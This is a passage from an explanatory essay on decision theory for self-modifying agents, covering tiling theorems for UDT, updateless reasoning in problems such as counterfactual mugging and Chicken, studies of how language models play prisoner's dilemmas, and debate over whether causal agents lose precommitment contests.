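| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know what it will do |

Suppose an edit at observation o would force the agent to respond to another observation, o′, with the act a′. The proof shows that the edit is no better than the agent's best ordinary response at o:

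- By Fine-Grained Fairness, the edit is worth the same as pretending to make it and responding to o′ with a′.
- That pair of responses can't be worth more than the best pair available.
- By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can get at least as much if it makes its best response at o and leaves o′ to the calculation of the best pair.
- By Action Coordination, this calculation gives the same response at o′ as UDT 1.0 would.
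- By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already knows it will follow UDT 1.0 at o′. The condition therefore adds nothing, and what remains is the value of its best ordinary response at o.

This agent has to trust a decision it hasn't made yet. It knows only which rule will produce its response to o′, and it concludes that it doesn't need to commit to a response now. The theorem still doesn't cover the agent with the buttons, which violates Action Coordination because red looks best on its own but green is part of the best pair.

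Demski and colleagues consider Faith in Joint Argmax too strong. Suppose an agent values the best pair of responses at 0.9 but thinks its later calculation has a 20% chance of going wrong and selecting a pair worth 0.5. It values deferring the choice at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82, so it would rather commit to the response now. Faith in Joint Argmax rules out such self-doubt. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and concede that it nearly violates the Vingean Principle.

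They also object that the proof relies on the agent having expectations about its own expectations, and that the known framework for handling these without contradiction is not computationally feasible. Their other criticism is that the limits on self-modification are severe. They expect to be able to loosen these limits considerably, but think some limit will remain for agents that learn, because an agent can't observe in a finite time how well a permanent change to itself has worked out.

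### Accidents and mistaken calculations

Demski's follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), drops the separate class of self-modifying actions that always work. Instead, the agent may assign any action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is more realistic, since a robot can damage its circuits by walking into a puddle as well as by using a soldering iron. Demski describes the paper as an incremental improvement on the earlier work.

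*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* is another attempt to make the theorems more realistic. It concerns logical omniscience, the ability to see at once everything that follows from one's beliefs. The paper is unsigned, but Eduard Kapelko probably wrote it. On the home page of the website that hosts it, *Welcome to my digital garden!*, a doctoral student in mathematics named Ed lists Kapelko's *Cyclic Ablation* (2025) among his projects.

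The paper first allows Faith in Joint Argmax to fail by some amount ε. This error does not grow in the rest of the proof, so no edit can look better than the best ordinary action by more than ε. The agent that valued its later choice at 0.82 instead of 0.9 would therefore give up at most 0.08 to fix its response now.

The agent then faces the same decision repeatedly and learns from its rewards. Under further conditions, its preference for editing itself, averaged over all rounds so far, tends to zero. The preference can still recur forever. For example, an agent that wanted to edit itself only in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on would want to do so 1,000 times in the first million rounds, and the average would still tend to zero. Acting on the preference in one of those rounds could be enough to change its later behaviour.

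One of the further conditions is that an agent's response to one observation is no evidence about its response to another. Kapelko, if he is the author, gives an example of what can go wrong without this condition. Response A is worth 0.9 if the agent does the more helpful thing elsewhere and 0.2 if it does the less helpful thing. Response B is worth 0.8 or 0.1 in the same cases, so A is always better by 0.1. But suppose choosing A is a sure sign that the agent will do the less helpful thing elsewhere, and choosing B that it will do the more helpful thing. UDT 1.0 then values A at 0.2 and B at 0.8, and chooses B. An edit that secured both A and the more helpful act would be worth 0.9.

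The paper offers two ways to do without this condition. The first is to assume a weaker condition, but then the agent may be stable only within a limited set of policies that excludes the best one. The second is for the agent to commit to trying every combination of responses repeatedly, at ever longer intervals. This requires no irreversible edits, because Fine-Grained Fairness lets the agent learn an edit's value by pretending to make it and then responding as the edit would force it to. However, the agent needs endless repetitions of the same problem, so exploration doesn't help an agent that faces a decision only once.

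### What fairness leaves out

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that, as far as they know, FDT is stable in fair problems. They support this with examples but offer no proof. In one example, a blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay, but when the agent would refuse, she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time.

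Unlike a causal or evidential agent, an FDT agent refuses to pay even after receiving the letter, because refusing costs such agents 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, while paying costs them $1,000. It also doesn't want to switch to CDT temporarily in order to pay, because it regards an agent that would make that switch as one that pays. If the error rate were above 0.1%, an FDT agent would pay.

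Yudkowsky and Soares admit they can't yet say exactly what makes a problem fair. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what agents do, yet the FDT agent always loses, while a causal agent might win. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the problem unfair to the FDT agent, but know of no principled way to turn it into an equivalent problem for other agents.

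This problem may also give an FDT agent a reason to rewrite itself. Suppose the agent can edit its code and the copy cannot. If their shared procedure presses the left button, the agent can escape punishment by editing itself to press the right one, because the copy still presses left. If the procedure had pressed right from the start, the copy would have done so too, and the agent would have been punished. The same outward behaviour is therefore worth more when an edit produces it, which violates Policy Fairness.

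Finnveden's argument about son of EDT raises the same difficulty. In his example, Alice thinks her choice of successor is no evidence about Bob's side, although her successor's own decisions would be. A generous act is then worth less to her if she forces her successor to do it than if the successor decides to do it, but Fine-Grained Fairness requires the act to be worth the same either way. In a forum discussion, one participant doubted that this condition would usually hold. The choices of a person who programs an AI system probably correlate with other people's, while the system's choices a thousand years later may correlate mainly with those of other advanced AI systems.

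Policy Fairness is also a condition on an agent's beliefs, because its expectations are calculated from the agent's prior. Suppose an agent lives in a fair world but believes there is a 1% chance that some being pays $1,000 to anyone who edits their own code. If an edit costs $5, the agent's expected gain from making it is 0.01 × $1,000 − $5 = $5, so it edits itself and gets nothing in return.

Before he and his colleagues published their theorems, Demski (2024) wrote in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* that he knew of no tiling theorem for UDT, and that he expected an agent with a broad enough prior to modify itself out of ignorance. The theorems don't refute this, because they apply only to agents whose priors contain no such worlds, or contain ones whose effects happen to cancel out.

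### Many fixed points

The proof for UDT 1.1 applies to many other theories. It uses two facts: the agent chooses the policy with the highest value, and a policy has the same value as its effective policy. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent arrives at those values. It would even cover an agent that always chose the policy with the lowest expected utility, because that agent would also rank a self-modifying policy no higher than an ordinary policy with the same effects.

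Agents at different fixed points may have different priors. Demski imagines a UDT agent whose prior gives a 50% chance of ending up in a world of lizards, who richly reward agents for acting as if they updated on their observations. Paying Omega in counterfactual mugging is worth $45 on Earth, so if the lizards' reward for refusing is worth more than that, the agent will refuse even on Earth. A UDT agent that had never considered lizards would pay. Neither agent has a reason to change, because each follows the best policy under its own prior.

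Two stable agents can each judge the other's policy worse than their own, and so would turn down an offer to become the other. Suppose one agent's prior gives heads a 50% chance, while the other's makes heads certain. The first agent's policy is to pay Omega, which it values at $45, while it values refusing at zero. The second agent's policy is to refuse, which it also values at zero, while it values paying at −$10.

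Stable agents can also differ in how they treat counterfactuals. An updateless causal agent chooses the policy with the highest E(u | do(π* = π)), and the proof for UDT 1.1 applies to it if Policy Fairness holds for these causal expectations. In Retro Blackmail, this agent assumes it cannot influence the researcher's old copy of its code, so it pays the $100 million. It has no reason to rewrite itself, because by its own standard refusing would have cost it more.

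The table compares four stable agents. It assumes that Omega works from an agent's present code and the researcher from an older copy.

| Stable agent | Omega asks for $10 after heads | Retro Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| UDT 1.1, prior gives heads 50% | pays | would refuse, so no virus |
| UDT 1.1, prior makes heads certain | refuses | would refuse, so no virus |
| Updateless CDT, prior gives heads 50% | pays | pays $100 million |
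| Updateless CDT, prior makes heads certain | refuses | pays $100 million |

In the causal graphs of MacDermott and colleagues, predictions depend on the agent's policy. An updateless causal agent that applied these graphs to the researcher's copy would refuse to pay, and it too would be stable.

Meacham's two versions of cohesive decision theory divide in the same way. If the predictor acted before the agent was born, the evidential version recommends taking one box and the causal version recommends taking both, and each version still ranks its own strategy highest. Requiring a single rational ur-prior, as objective Bayesians do, would remove the differences in prior, but agents would still disagree about what their policies affect.

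### Stability and attraction

The tiling theorems start with an agent that already follows UDT and show that it has no strict reason to switch to another decision theory. They don't show that a CDT or EDT agent would become a UDT agent. *Seeking Collaborators*, a description of a research project on tiling, makes this limit explicit by defining tiling in terms of properties that the earlier and later agents both already have.

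*Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* assumes that sufficiently powerful agents would modify themselves to act roughly as UDT recommends, but only in future decisions. It finds no strong reason for them to discard what they already know. On this account, an agent that has seen the coin land heads before it rewrites itself will become the second agent in the table, because it will stop updating from then on but still refuse to pay Omega for that toss.

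The rules for successors let us prove a limited form of attraction. Suppose a causal agent can choose any code, and its successor judges all later edits by the standard and beliefs its parent had at time t. If making an edit is worth the same as pretending to make it and then acting as the edit would have forced the agent to act, the proof for UDT 1.1 also applies to the successor. A causal agent can therefore reach a fixed point in a single rewrite, and so can an evidential agent whose successor keeps the evidential standard. The two fixed points usually differ. They are the same under the conditions in which early commitment makes the two theories agree, but may not be if someone has already scanned the agents' code.

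Stability may not be desirable in an agent that has just begun to learn. Advocates of UDT sometimes ask why anyone would build an agent that updates if it will want to stop as soon as it can. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents* replies that designers should want an agent to keep updating at least until it knows as much as they do. Otherwise it may give up resources in the actual world to benefit worlds the designers know don't exist. The post suggests withholding the ability to self-modify during that period, or choosing a prior that makes the agent cautious about using it.

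No theorem could show that self-modification leads every agent to the same decision theory, because an agent that starts at one fixed point has no strict reason to move to another. A convergence theorem would have to restrict the starting points, for example to causal and evidential agents that have the same beliefs and start before anyone has examined them.

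## What an agent has learned before it first reflects

Two agents with the same decision theory, values and prior can still build different successors if one knew more when it rewrote itself. Each successor keeps learning, but it uses what it learns only to carry out the policy its parent chose, not to rank the policies again.

In counterfactual mugging, an agent that follows causal or evidential decision theory and has already seen the coin land heads builds a successor that refuses to pay. But agents will often have some evidence about the coin without having seen how it landed.

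### Sample flips before the toss

Demski and colleagues vary the problem to include such evidence. Omega now uses a biased coin, and every bias is equally likely. Before the toss that counts, the agent watches some sample flips. Omega still asks for $10 on heads, and on tails it still decides whether to pay $100 by working out what the agent would have done on heads. It could do this in two ways:

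- In Version A, Omega considers only what the agent would do after the sample flips it actually saw.
- In Version B, Omega considers every run of sample flips the agent might have seen, and pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's total probability of paying.

Let q be the probability of heads, given the sample flips. In Version A, paying is worth (1 − q) × $100 − q × $10, which is positive if q is below 10/11. After n heads in a row, q is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight heads, q is 0.9, so paying is worth $1. After nine the agent is indifferent, and after ten it refuses.

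In Version B, a UDT 1.1 agent pays no matter what it has seen. To see why, suppose it is considering a rule to pay after ten heads in a row. Under the prior, the probability of ten heads is 1/11, the probability of ten heads and then an eleventh is 1/12, and the probability of ten heads and then tails is 1/132.

| Rule to pay after ten heads | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 1/132 × $100 = $0.76 | 1/2 × 1/11 × $100 = $4.55 |
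| Expected cost | 1/12 × $10 = $0.83 | 1/12 × $10 = $0.83 |
| Decision | refuse | pay |

In Version A, the rule earns money only if ten heads are followed by tails. In Version B, it makes Omega more likely to pay on tails, whatever the sample flips were. Demski and colleagues conclude that UDT 1.1 acts as if it had updated on information exactly when Omega's reasoning takes that information into account. In general, a UDT agent acts like an updating agent when its response to one observation hardly affects how likely the other observations are or how well things go after them.

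The date of a rewrite can therefore also matter. Suppose a causal or evidential agent rewrites itself either before the sample flips or just after seeing ten heads, and Omega reads the new code. In Version A, both successors refuse to pay after ten heads. In Version B, the early successor pays. The late one refuses, because its parent gave heads a probability of 11/12 and valued paying at 1/12 × 1/11 × $100 − 11/12 × $10 = −$8.41. The late parent would still write a successor that pays after any other run of flips, because this makes Omega more likely to pay on tails and the successor will never actually face those runs.

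### Facts learned by computing

An agent can also learn by calculating. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Martín Soto replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Suppose Omega asks for $10 if the trillionth digit is even, and if it is odd, pays $100 to an agent that would have paid if it were even. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit should think odd and even equally likely, so it values a policy of paying at $45. If it calculates that the digit is even, it values paying at −$10.

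A calculation is harder to set aside than an observation. Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, pointed out that an agent might compute the digit while working out which policy is best, even if nobody had told it the answer. He proposed giving the part of the agent that chooses the policy a small, fixed amount of computation. The agent treats anything that part can't calculate within the limit as something it will observe later, and the policy specifies how to respond.

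Such a policy is equivalent to a program. A program can perform the harder calculations and act on the results, and any program can serve as a policy for responding to its own output. Garrabrant therefore describes an agent that is updateless about logic as a limited agent choosing which program to run once it has more computing power. An agent that chooses the code for its later, more powerful self is also building its successor, so he concludes that "updateless X" and "son of X" are the same thing for any decision theory X, if the agent gains computing power over time and can rewrite itself. One still has to specify which theory the limited agent uses to choose the program.

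If Garrabrant is right, an agent that was updateless from the start and one that became updateless by rewriting itself differ only in how early they chose their program. But his argument assumes that choosing a program is evidence about the same things as following it later. Alice's defect-bot, in Finnveden's example, shows that this assumption can be false.

### How much to think before choosing

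Wei Dai had proposed something similar in 2011, and he replied to Garrabrant with a dilemma about how much computation the limited agent should get. If it gets too little, its probabilities for mathematical claims will be unreliable, and it may choose a terrible program. If it gets too much, it will learn facts that make it miss out on bargains with agents it can't communicate with, where each side has to work out what the other would do. Builders of rival AI systems might also cut the thinking short so that their own systems could commit first. Dai said he wanted to avoid the dilemma but didn't know how.

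Garrabrant planned to leave the amount of computation adjustable. He hoped to prove that an agent does well on sufficiently distant problems if that amount is large enough. He granted that this wouldn't solve the problem, but thought it might show what a solution would achieve.

The setting was to be a stage in the run of a logical inductor, a procedure that Garrabrant and others devised to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them over time. Demski and colleagues warn that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so a commitment based on them would be basically arbitrary. They want an agent to treat its calculations the way UDT 1.1 treats the sample flips, acting as though it had updated on them whenever that is advantageous.

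They don't yet know how to build such an agent. One difficulty is that a calculation changes an agent's beliefs gradually, so there may be no single observation for a policy to respond to. They suggest making the policy a function of everything the agent believes. But a statement that lists all the agent's probabilities is far longer than any statement the inductor has assigned a probability to, so the agent can't compare the states of belief it might end up in. Sam Eisenstat has found a way to avoid this particular problem by imposing extra conditions on the inductor's beliefs about very long statements.

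One of Soto's readers prefers an agent that updates on every calculation and is updateless only about observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it still cooperates in the more common Newcomb-like problems. It loses money when Omega uses a digit of pi, but the reader expects such cases to be rare. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between calculations and observations. He also worries that other agents will not give up the advantage of ignoring some calculations. The reader's line seems workable for a single agent, which can keep track of what it worked out for itself. The worry about other agents is harder to answer, because the agent can't make them adopt the same rule.

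### Mistaken priors and clashing priors

Agents with reasonable but different priors usually come to agree as they see more evidence. Wyeth relies on this to excuse the arbitrariness of priors, but says the excuse doesn't work for updateless agents, because they keep acting on their earliest beliefs.

Wyeth also asks how far back an agent's commitments should go. He spent a week talking with updateless decision theorists and found no agreed answer. On the strongest view, commitments go back to before the agent existed, since someone may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. The agent would then have known nothing about the universe except, perhaps, what it could work out by pure reason. If commitments start later, once the agent knows some basic facts, it is unclear why it shouldn't just bind itself then. His explanation is that a new agent doesn't have the computing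 power to think through every commitment it might want. He allows that someone might design a prior that makes nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is smart enough to judge them.

Yudkowsky objected to any suggestion that updateless agents are afraid of information. On his account, an updateless agent learns by responding to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agrees, and says his concern is which acts the agent should let depend on which information. If an act depends on more information, the agent can respond better to its circumstances, but others may be able to exploit that dependence. Agents have to make this tradeoff using their priors, so different agents will make it differently. An agent can't solve the problem by learning everything first and choosing later what to use, because that choice would itself depend on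 everything it had learned.

Updateless agents can do badly in the game of Chicken by committing before they learn about each other. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) uses a version in which a driver gets 0 for daring when the other swerves, −1 for swerving when the other dares, and −10 if both dare. Suppose two updateless agents play, and each thinks there is a 95% chance that the other is a predictor that will swerve if it foresees a commitment to dare, and a 5% chance that the other will dare regardless. Each expects 0.05 × (−10) = −0.5 from daring and −1 from swerving, because either kind of opponent would dare if it swerved. Both commit to daring and get −10. An agent that waited to see the other's commitment would have swerved and got −1.

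Each agent's policy was the best one by its own prior, but each agent's prior made it likely that the other would give way. Soto compares committing on one's prior to betting everything on being right, and suggests that agents that update may survive longer. But he adds that they could also lose most of their resources to agents that exploit them.

This bears on whether a shared commitment to updatelessness would lead agents to the same decision theory. An agent can be updateless about some kinds of information and update on others, so there are many partly updateless theories. Soto thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligent systems will converge on the same level of updatelessness.

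### Open-minded updatelessness

Macé and colleagues propose a compromise for agents that discover possibilities they hadn't thought of when they made their commitments. An open-minded updateless agent works out what prior it should have started with had it known of these possibilities. It then follows the policy that is best under that prior, among those consistent with what it has done so far. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibilities and keeps to its plan.

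In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor that moves first. She has never considered that some drivers might dare no matter what she does, so she plans to dare. The other driver then dares, and she realises that such drivers could exist. If p is the probability she should have given them at the start, a policy of daring is worth −10p and a policy of swerving when the other driver dares is worth −1, so she swerves if p is greater than one-tenth.

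Alice revises her prior without updating it on what she has seen. Suppose she decides that p should have been 5%. An ordinary predictor would have foreseen that she would dare, and swerved, so the driver in front of her must be reckless. An agent that updated on this would swerve, but open-minded Alice dares and crashes.

Others can also exploit her open-mindedness. If she would set p at 50%, an ordinary predictor can dare on purpose, knowing that she will then think of reckless drivers and swerve. She gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have made the predictor swerve and got 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always avoid this kind of exploitation if it follows the policy that is best by its revised prior. They think it should follow that policy and accept the risk.

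Open-minded updatelessness is not known to be a fixed point, because an open-minded agent might want to rewrite itself as a closed-minded one. It might do so if being open-minded used more computing power, or if the agent expected to end up with beliefs or preferences it doesn't now endorse. It might also do so because other agents can simulate a closed-minded policy more easily, which would make the policy a more effective commitment.

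### Demski's defence

Demski, who says in *Coherent Care* that he is not arguing that UDT is the perfect decision theory, has defended the open-minded version at length. He imagines Omega returning every week to ask for $100, each time on the basis of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 a week. An agent using UDT pays every week forever, because the calculation never changes. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week many people would feel foolish for spending so much on a world that never existed. Some of his readers were happy to keep paying, and he conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share his intuition.

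Demski's argument about designing an AI system is stronger. Suppose people want a system to act on their own prior, but can't tell which of two candidates that is, and acting on the wrong one would be catastrophic. They would want the system to find out which prior is theirs and use it, rather than act forever on a 50–50 mixture. Demski thinks people are in the same position, because they are still working out which prior they endorse. It would be premature for them to commit to UDT with the prior they have today.

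One reader replied that an ordinary UDT agent would investigate anyway, since a policy of investigating and then acting on the answer has the highest expected value. *Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) shows when this is true. Suppose people value either rainbows or puppies, with equal probability, and a powerful AI system will quickly find out which. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The last column below assumes that people also want what they value in the world where humans turned out to value the other thing.

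| Policy | People care only about their own world | People care equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Make whichever people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |

In the first case, UDT makes whatever people turn out to value. In the second, it makes rainbows even if it soon learns that people want puppies.

Demski's remedy is to treat the two hypotheses about human values as parties to a bargain. If they can't agree, the system does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise it picks the policy that maximises the product of their gains over that fallback, so the result is at least as good as the fallback by either hypothesis. In the last column, the fallback is worth 100 by the rainbow hypothesis and 90 by the puppy hypothesis. Always making rainbows would be worth 0 by the puppy hypothesis, so the bargain rules it out.

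Bargaining can also limit how often an agent pays Omega. Demski imagines an agent with $500 that will get five visits, all based on the same coin, and that maximises the product of its final wealth on heads and its final wealth on tails. Paying twice leaves it with $300 in one case and $20,500 in the other, a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million and paying once gives 4.2 million, so it pays twice and then stops.

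The same reader thought that making only rainbows was right in the second case, because rainbows take fewer resources and, under both hypotheses, it doesn't matter which world they are in. Demski answered that this would be true if the 50–50 split represented what people want, but he meant it to represent their uncertainty about what they want. He admits that his rule works poorly when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values. No policy can then do better under both, so the product of the gains can't be positive, and the rule gives no reason to choose improvements under the other hypotheses.

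If the system can edit itself and judges edits by its original prior, it would remove the bargain, because by that prior making only rainbows is worth 100 and the bargain is worth 95. To keep the bargain, it would have to use the bargained prior for edits as well.

### Systems that reflect after training

Wyeth's newborn agent chooses its policy before it knows anything. A language model is in nearly the opposite position, because its developers train it on an enormous body of text, which may include the arguments about Newcomb's problem, before it first considers which decision theory to follow. Even if it could bind itself on its first day of use, it would do so after this training.

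An agent that follows CDT can usefully commit itself only when dealing with parties that will examine its rewritten version, not with those that rely on earlier versions of the model or on records of how similar systems behave.

If the system follows EDT, many predictions from those older sources remain open, but training closes some of them by revealing how they turned out. If a document in the training data reports that Omega's coin landed heads, and the system believes it, then a policy of paying is worth −$10. Training also teaches the system a lot of mathematics, which closes some bargains of the kind Dai had in mind. The effect of a fact depends on the probability the system gives it when choosing its policy, and the system may be unable to recall a fact that appeared in its training data.

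If the system follows UDT with a prior from before training, it could in principle still make any of these commitments, but it would first have to find that prior. A network usually starts as random numbers, which don't amount to beliefs about coins or other agents, and training leaves no record of what the system believed before it saw any text. It could instead reconstruct a prior by asking what an agent with no evidence ought to believe, as Meacham's ur-prior requires, or by averaging over the initial beliefs it might have had.

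Reconstructing a prior is fairly easy for coins and digits of pi, because the system can see that neither outcome was favoured. It could know that the digit is even, reconstruct a probability of one-half and pay Omega. Working out what probability an agent with no evidence should give to a rival backing down in a game of Chicken is much harder. Any estimate will probably draw on what the system learned in training about people and other AI systems. If so, the system is partly updating after all, and another system trained on different text may reconstruct a different prior. The result could be another crash, even if both systems follow UDT perfectly.

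A system that follows CDT or EDT has no reason to attempt the reconstruction, because by its current beliefs paying Omega just loses money. Only a system that is already updateless, because of its training or because it accepted an argument for being so, would want to recover its old prior.

Soto expects that a newly built system that knows about as much game theory as people do today would be in much the same position as they are. It would find a few commitments clearly good and a few clearly bad. For most, it would have to guess whether to commit at once or think further.

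### What training teaches

The decision theory a system applies when it first reflects will depend partly on how its developers trained it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards. An early theoretical paper, *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021), studied "value-based" reinforcement learners, which estimate how much reward each act brings and increasingly choose the act with the highest estimate.

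In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor foresees the probability p with which the learner takes one box, but not the individual choice. Taking one box pays 10p on average, and taking both pays 10p + 5. A learner that always takes one box (p = 1) therefore earns 10, and one that always takes both (p = 0) earns 5. But at any p, taking both pays 5 more than taking one, so the learner's estimates lead it towards taking both.

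Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and never entirely stops experimenting, the policy must be ratifiable, which here means always taking both boxes. A learner that stops experimenting could get stuck taking only one box. In other problems, some learners never settle on any policy.

What the agent learns depends on what the predictor can foresee. If the predictor foresees each choice with fixed accuracy and the learner can't fool it by randomising, the reward depends only on the act. An ordinary learner then finds that taking one box earns more reward. So the same learning method can produce an agent that behaves like a causal or an evidential theorist, depending on the predictor it trains against.

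Bell and colleagues studied simple learners and left for later work other methods, including the policy-gradient methods that developers often use on language models. They cite earlier work in which learners assign values to whole policies and so come to prefer the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) studies agents that evaluate policies more directly, planning for the worst expected outcome among those they consider possible.

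Whoever rewards an agent may have a decision theory too. Oesterheld (2019) considers an agent that tries to maximise the score an overseer gives it, where the overseer scores each act by its expected utility. The agent's own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate the scores then both guide the agent. Which of the two describes the agent's behaviour depends on the situation, so developers could pass on a decision theory without meaning to.

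Training has not given all language models the same dispositions. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth. Anthropic's models all had cooperation rates between 69% and 72%, while Google's ranged from 8% to 57%. These figures aren't enough to determine which decision theory a model follows, because an agent that follows causal decision theory also has reason to cooperate if the other player might retaliate in a later round.

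Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They had nine models play a single round and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%, and most of those six had switched by 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, and it stopped cooperating at higher scores.

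The models' written reasoning suggests why they differed. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as outside its control, which is the causal argument for defecting. Other models took the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, but they still had to decide what that player would do in the remaining cases. With the payoffs from Soares and Fallenstein's example and a score of 70%, cooperating is worth 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. If the other player always defects in the remaining 30% of cases, defecting is worth 1, so the model should cooperate. If the other player instead does the opposite of what the model does in those cases, defecting is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6, so the model should defect.

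The models might also have cooperated because they cared about the other player, as Schwarz would recommend. Kundu and colleagues found little sign of this. They used another language model to classify the reasons the models gave, which were nearly always about their own payoff and rarely about the players' joint welfare.

Even so, the models may not have a settled evidential theory. Three of them cooperated after learning only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the researchers described the same information as a measure of difference. An agent whose choices depend this much on wording could build different successors depending on how the question of rewriting itself first came up.

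More capable models seem to lean towards EDT. Kundu and colleagues report that Oesterheld and others first found this trend, and that Anthropic found it again when evaluating Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026. If the trend continues, systems from different developers may begin reflecting with more similar decision theories than their differences in cooperation suggest.

The trend doesn't show whether training makes models updateless. A commenter on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a discussion of Anthropic's report on the model, looked at the questions where the model didn't fully agree with EDT. The commenter thought EDT, updateless EDT and FDT gave the same answer on 13 of them. Only two separated ordinary EDT from the other theories, too few to tell whether the model would pay Omega after seeing heads.

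## Whether the remaining differences matter

If causal and evidential agents both rewrite themselves early and well, their successors differ only over predictions and correlations older than the rewrite. In 2018, Michael Cohen doubted that such differences would matter much. He thought it more than 99% likely that humanity's future would be secure if people built a superintelligent causal agent with the right goals. He knew the agent would soon replace itself, but he trusted its replacement too.

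Yudkowsky disagreed. He argued that an agent following logical decision theory (LDT), the family that includes FDT, could take almost everything a causal agent stood to gain from their dealings. He also argued that the causal agent couldn't fix this by rewriting itself, because its descendants would inherit the weakness.

### The Ultimatum Game

Yudkowsky's example was the Ultimatum Game, which two players play once. The Proposer suggests how to divide $10, and the Responder accepts or refuses. If the Responder refuses, both get nothing.

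A causal Responder accepts even one cent, because it would get nothing by refusing. An evidential Responder does the same, since it has already seen the offer and refusing can't be evidence of a better one. An LDT Proposer that foresees this offers as little as possible, as Yudkowsky explains in *Ultimatum Game* (2016). An LDT Responder also does well against a causal Proposer, which predicts that the Responder would refuse anything less than $9.99 and so offers $9.99.

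The argument of 2018 extends this to successors:

1. A causal agent gives in to a demand it can't change, because one cent is better than nothing.
2. An LDT agent can work this out from the causal agent's code, so it adopts a policy of demanding $9.99.
3. The causal agent foresees this and considers building a stubborn successor, which would never give up more than $5.
4. The LDT agent has already worked out what kind of successor the causal agent would build. The causal agent therefore expects it to demand $9.99 from any successor, stubborn or not.
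5. Faced with that demand, a stubborn successor gets nothing and a yielding one gets a cent. The causal agent builds the yielding one, as the LDT agent predicted.

The successor that yields would make the same calculation if it designed its own successor. Yudkowsky concluded that causal agents and the agents they build "lose all the precommitment wars".

In the last step, the causal agent gains only a cent by building a successor that yields, so it has to be very sure that the LDT agent will hold out. If a stubborn successor has probability w of getting the LDT agent to settle for $5 each, it is worth w × $5, while a yielding one is worth $0.01. The causal agent should build the stubborn one if w is greater than 1 in 500. Yudkowsky's argument therefore works if the causal agent can prove from the LDT agent's code that the LDT agent will hold out, but it may fail if the causal agent has to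 guess.

A causal agent could also protect itself by caring about something besides money, as Schwarz recommends in other cases. If the causal agent would give up $2 to avoid rewarding an unfair demand, the LDT agent would have to leave it slightly more than $2.

An evidential agent can avoid being left with a cent if it rewrites itself before it learns what the LDT agent will demand. Building a stubborn successor is then evidence that the LDT agent predicted this and demanded less. If the LDT agent predicts perfectly and would split the money evenly with a stubborn successor, the evidential formula gives an expected payoff of $5 for building a stubborn successor and one cent for building a yielding one. But if the evidential agent has already heard a demand for $9.99, it would build a yielding successor.

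### Replies to the argument

Cohen asked whether a causal agent could make itself unexploitable before any dangerous rival existed. An LDT agent that appeared later would face the rewritten agent, so the rewrite would seem to come early enough. Yudkowsky answered that the LDT agent would ignore the rewrite and keep refusing. Cohen's question therefore challenges the fourth step, which depends on an LDT agent refusing even when it faces a successor designed to resist it.

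Cohen then asked how the LDT agent would decide which agents counted as the causal agent's descendants. They can't be all the agents created after the first causal agent, because some humans have followed CDT and so every future AI system would be a descendant. A causal AI system could also create new agents with its goals in many ways. If a person with a causal ancestor built an LDT system, would later LDT agents offer that system only one cent? This reply is also an objection to the fourth step, since an LDT agent can't single out descendants for harsh treatment if it can't identify them. Yudkowsky said that son of CDT was a well-defined algorithm, while Cohen thought it could be anything.

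The LDT agent may not need to trace the other agent's ancestry. Holding out helps it only if the other agent's designer, anticipating this, would make that agent yield. In Cohen's example, no causal agent compared a cent with nothing when designing the LDT system, so there is no reason to treat that system harshly because of a distant ancestor. But suppose two stubborn agents have identical code and a causal agent built only one of them. To discourage causal agents from building stubborn successors, the LDT agent would have to refuse a fair split with that one and accept it from the other, so it would need to know who built each.

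Linda Linsefors, who later worked with Bell on reinforcement learners in Newcomb's problem, objected to this assumption about what the LDT agent knows. A causal agent's successor could pretend it had always followed something like LDT, or leave its origin in doubt. With the right changes to its code, it would then no longer be exploitable.

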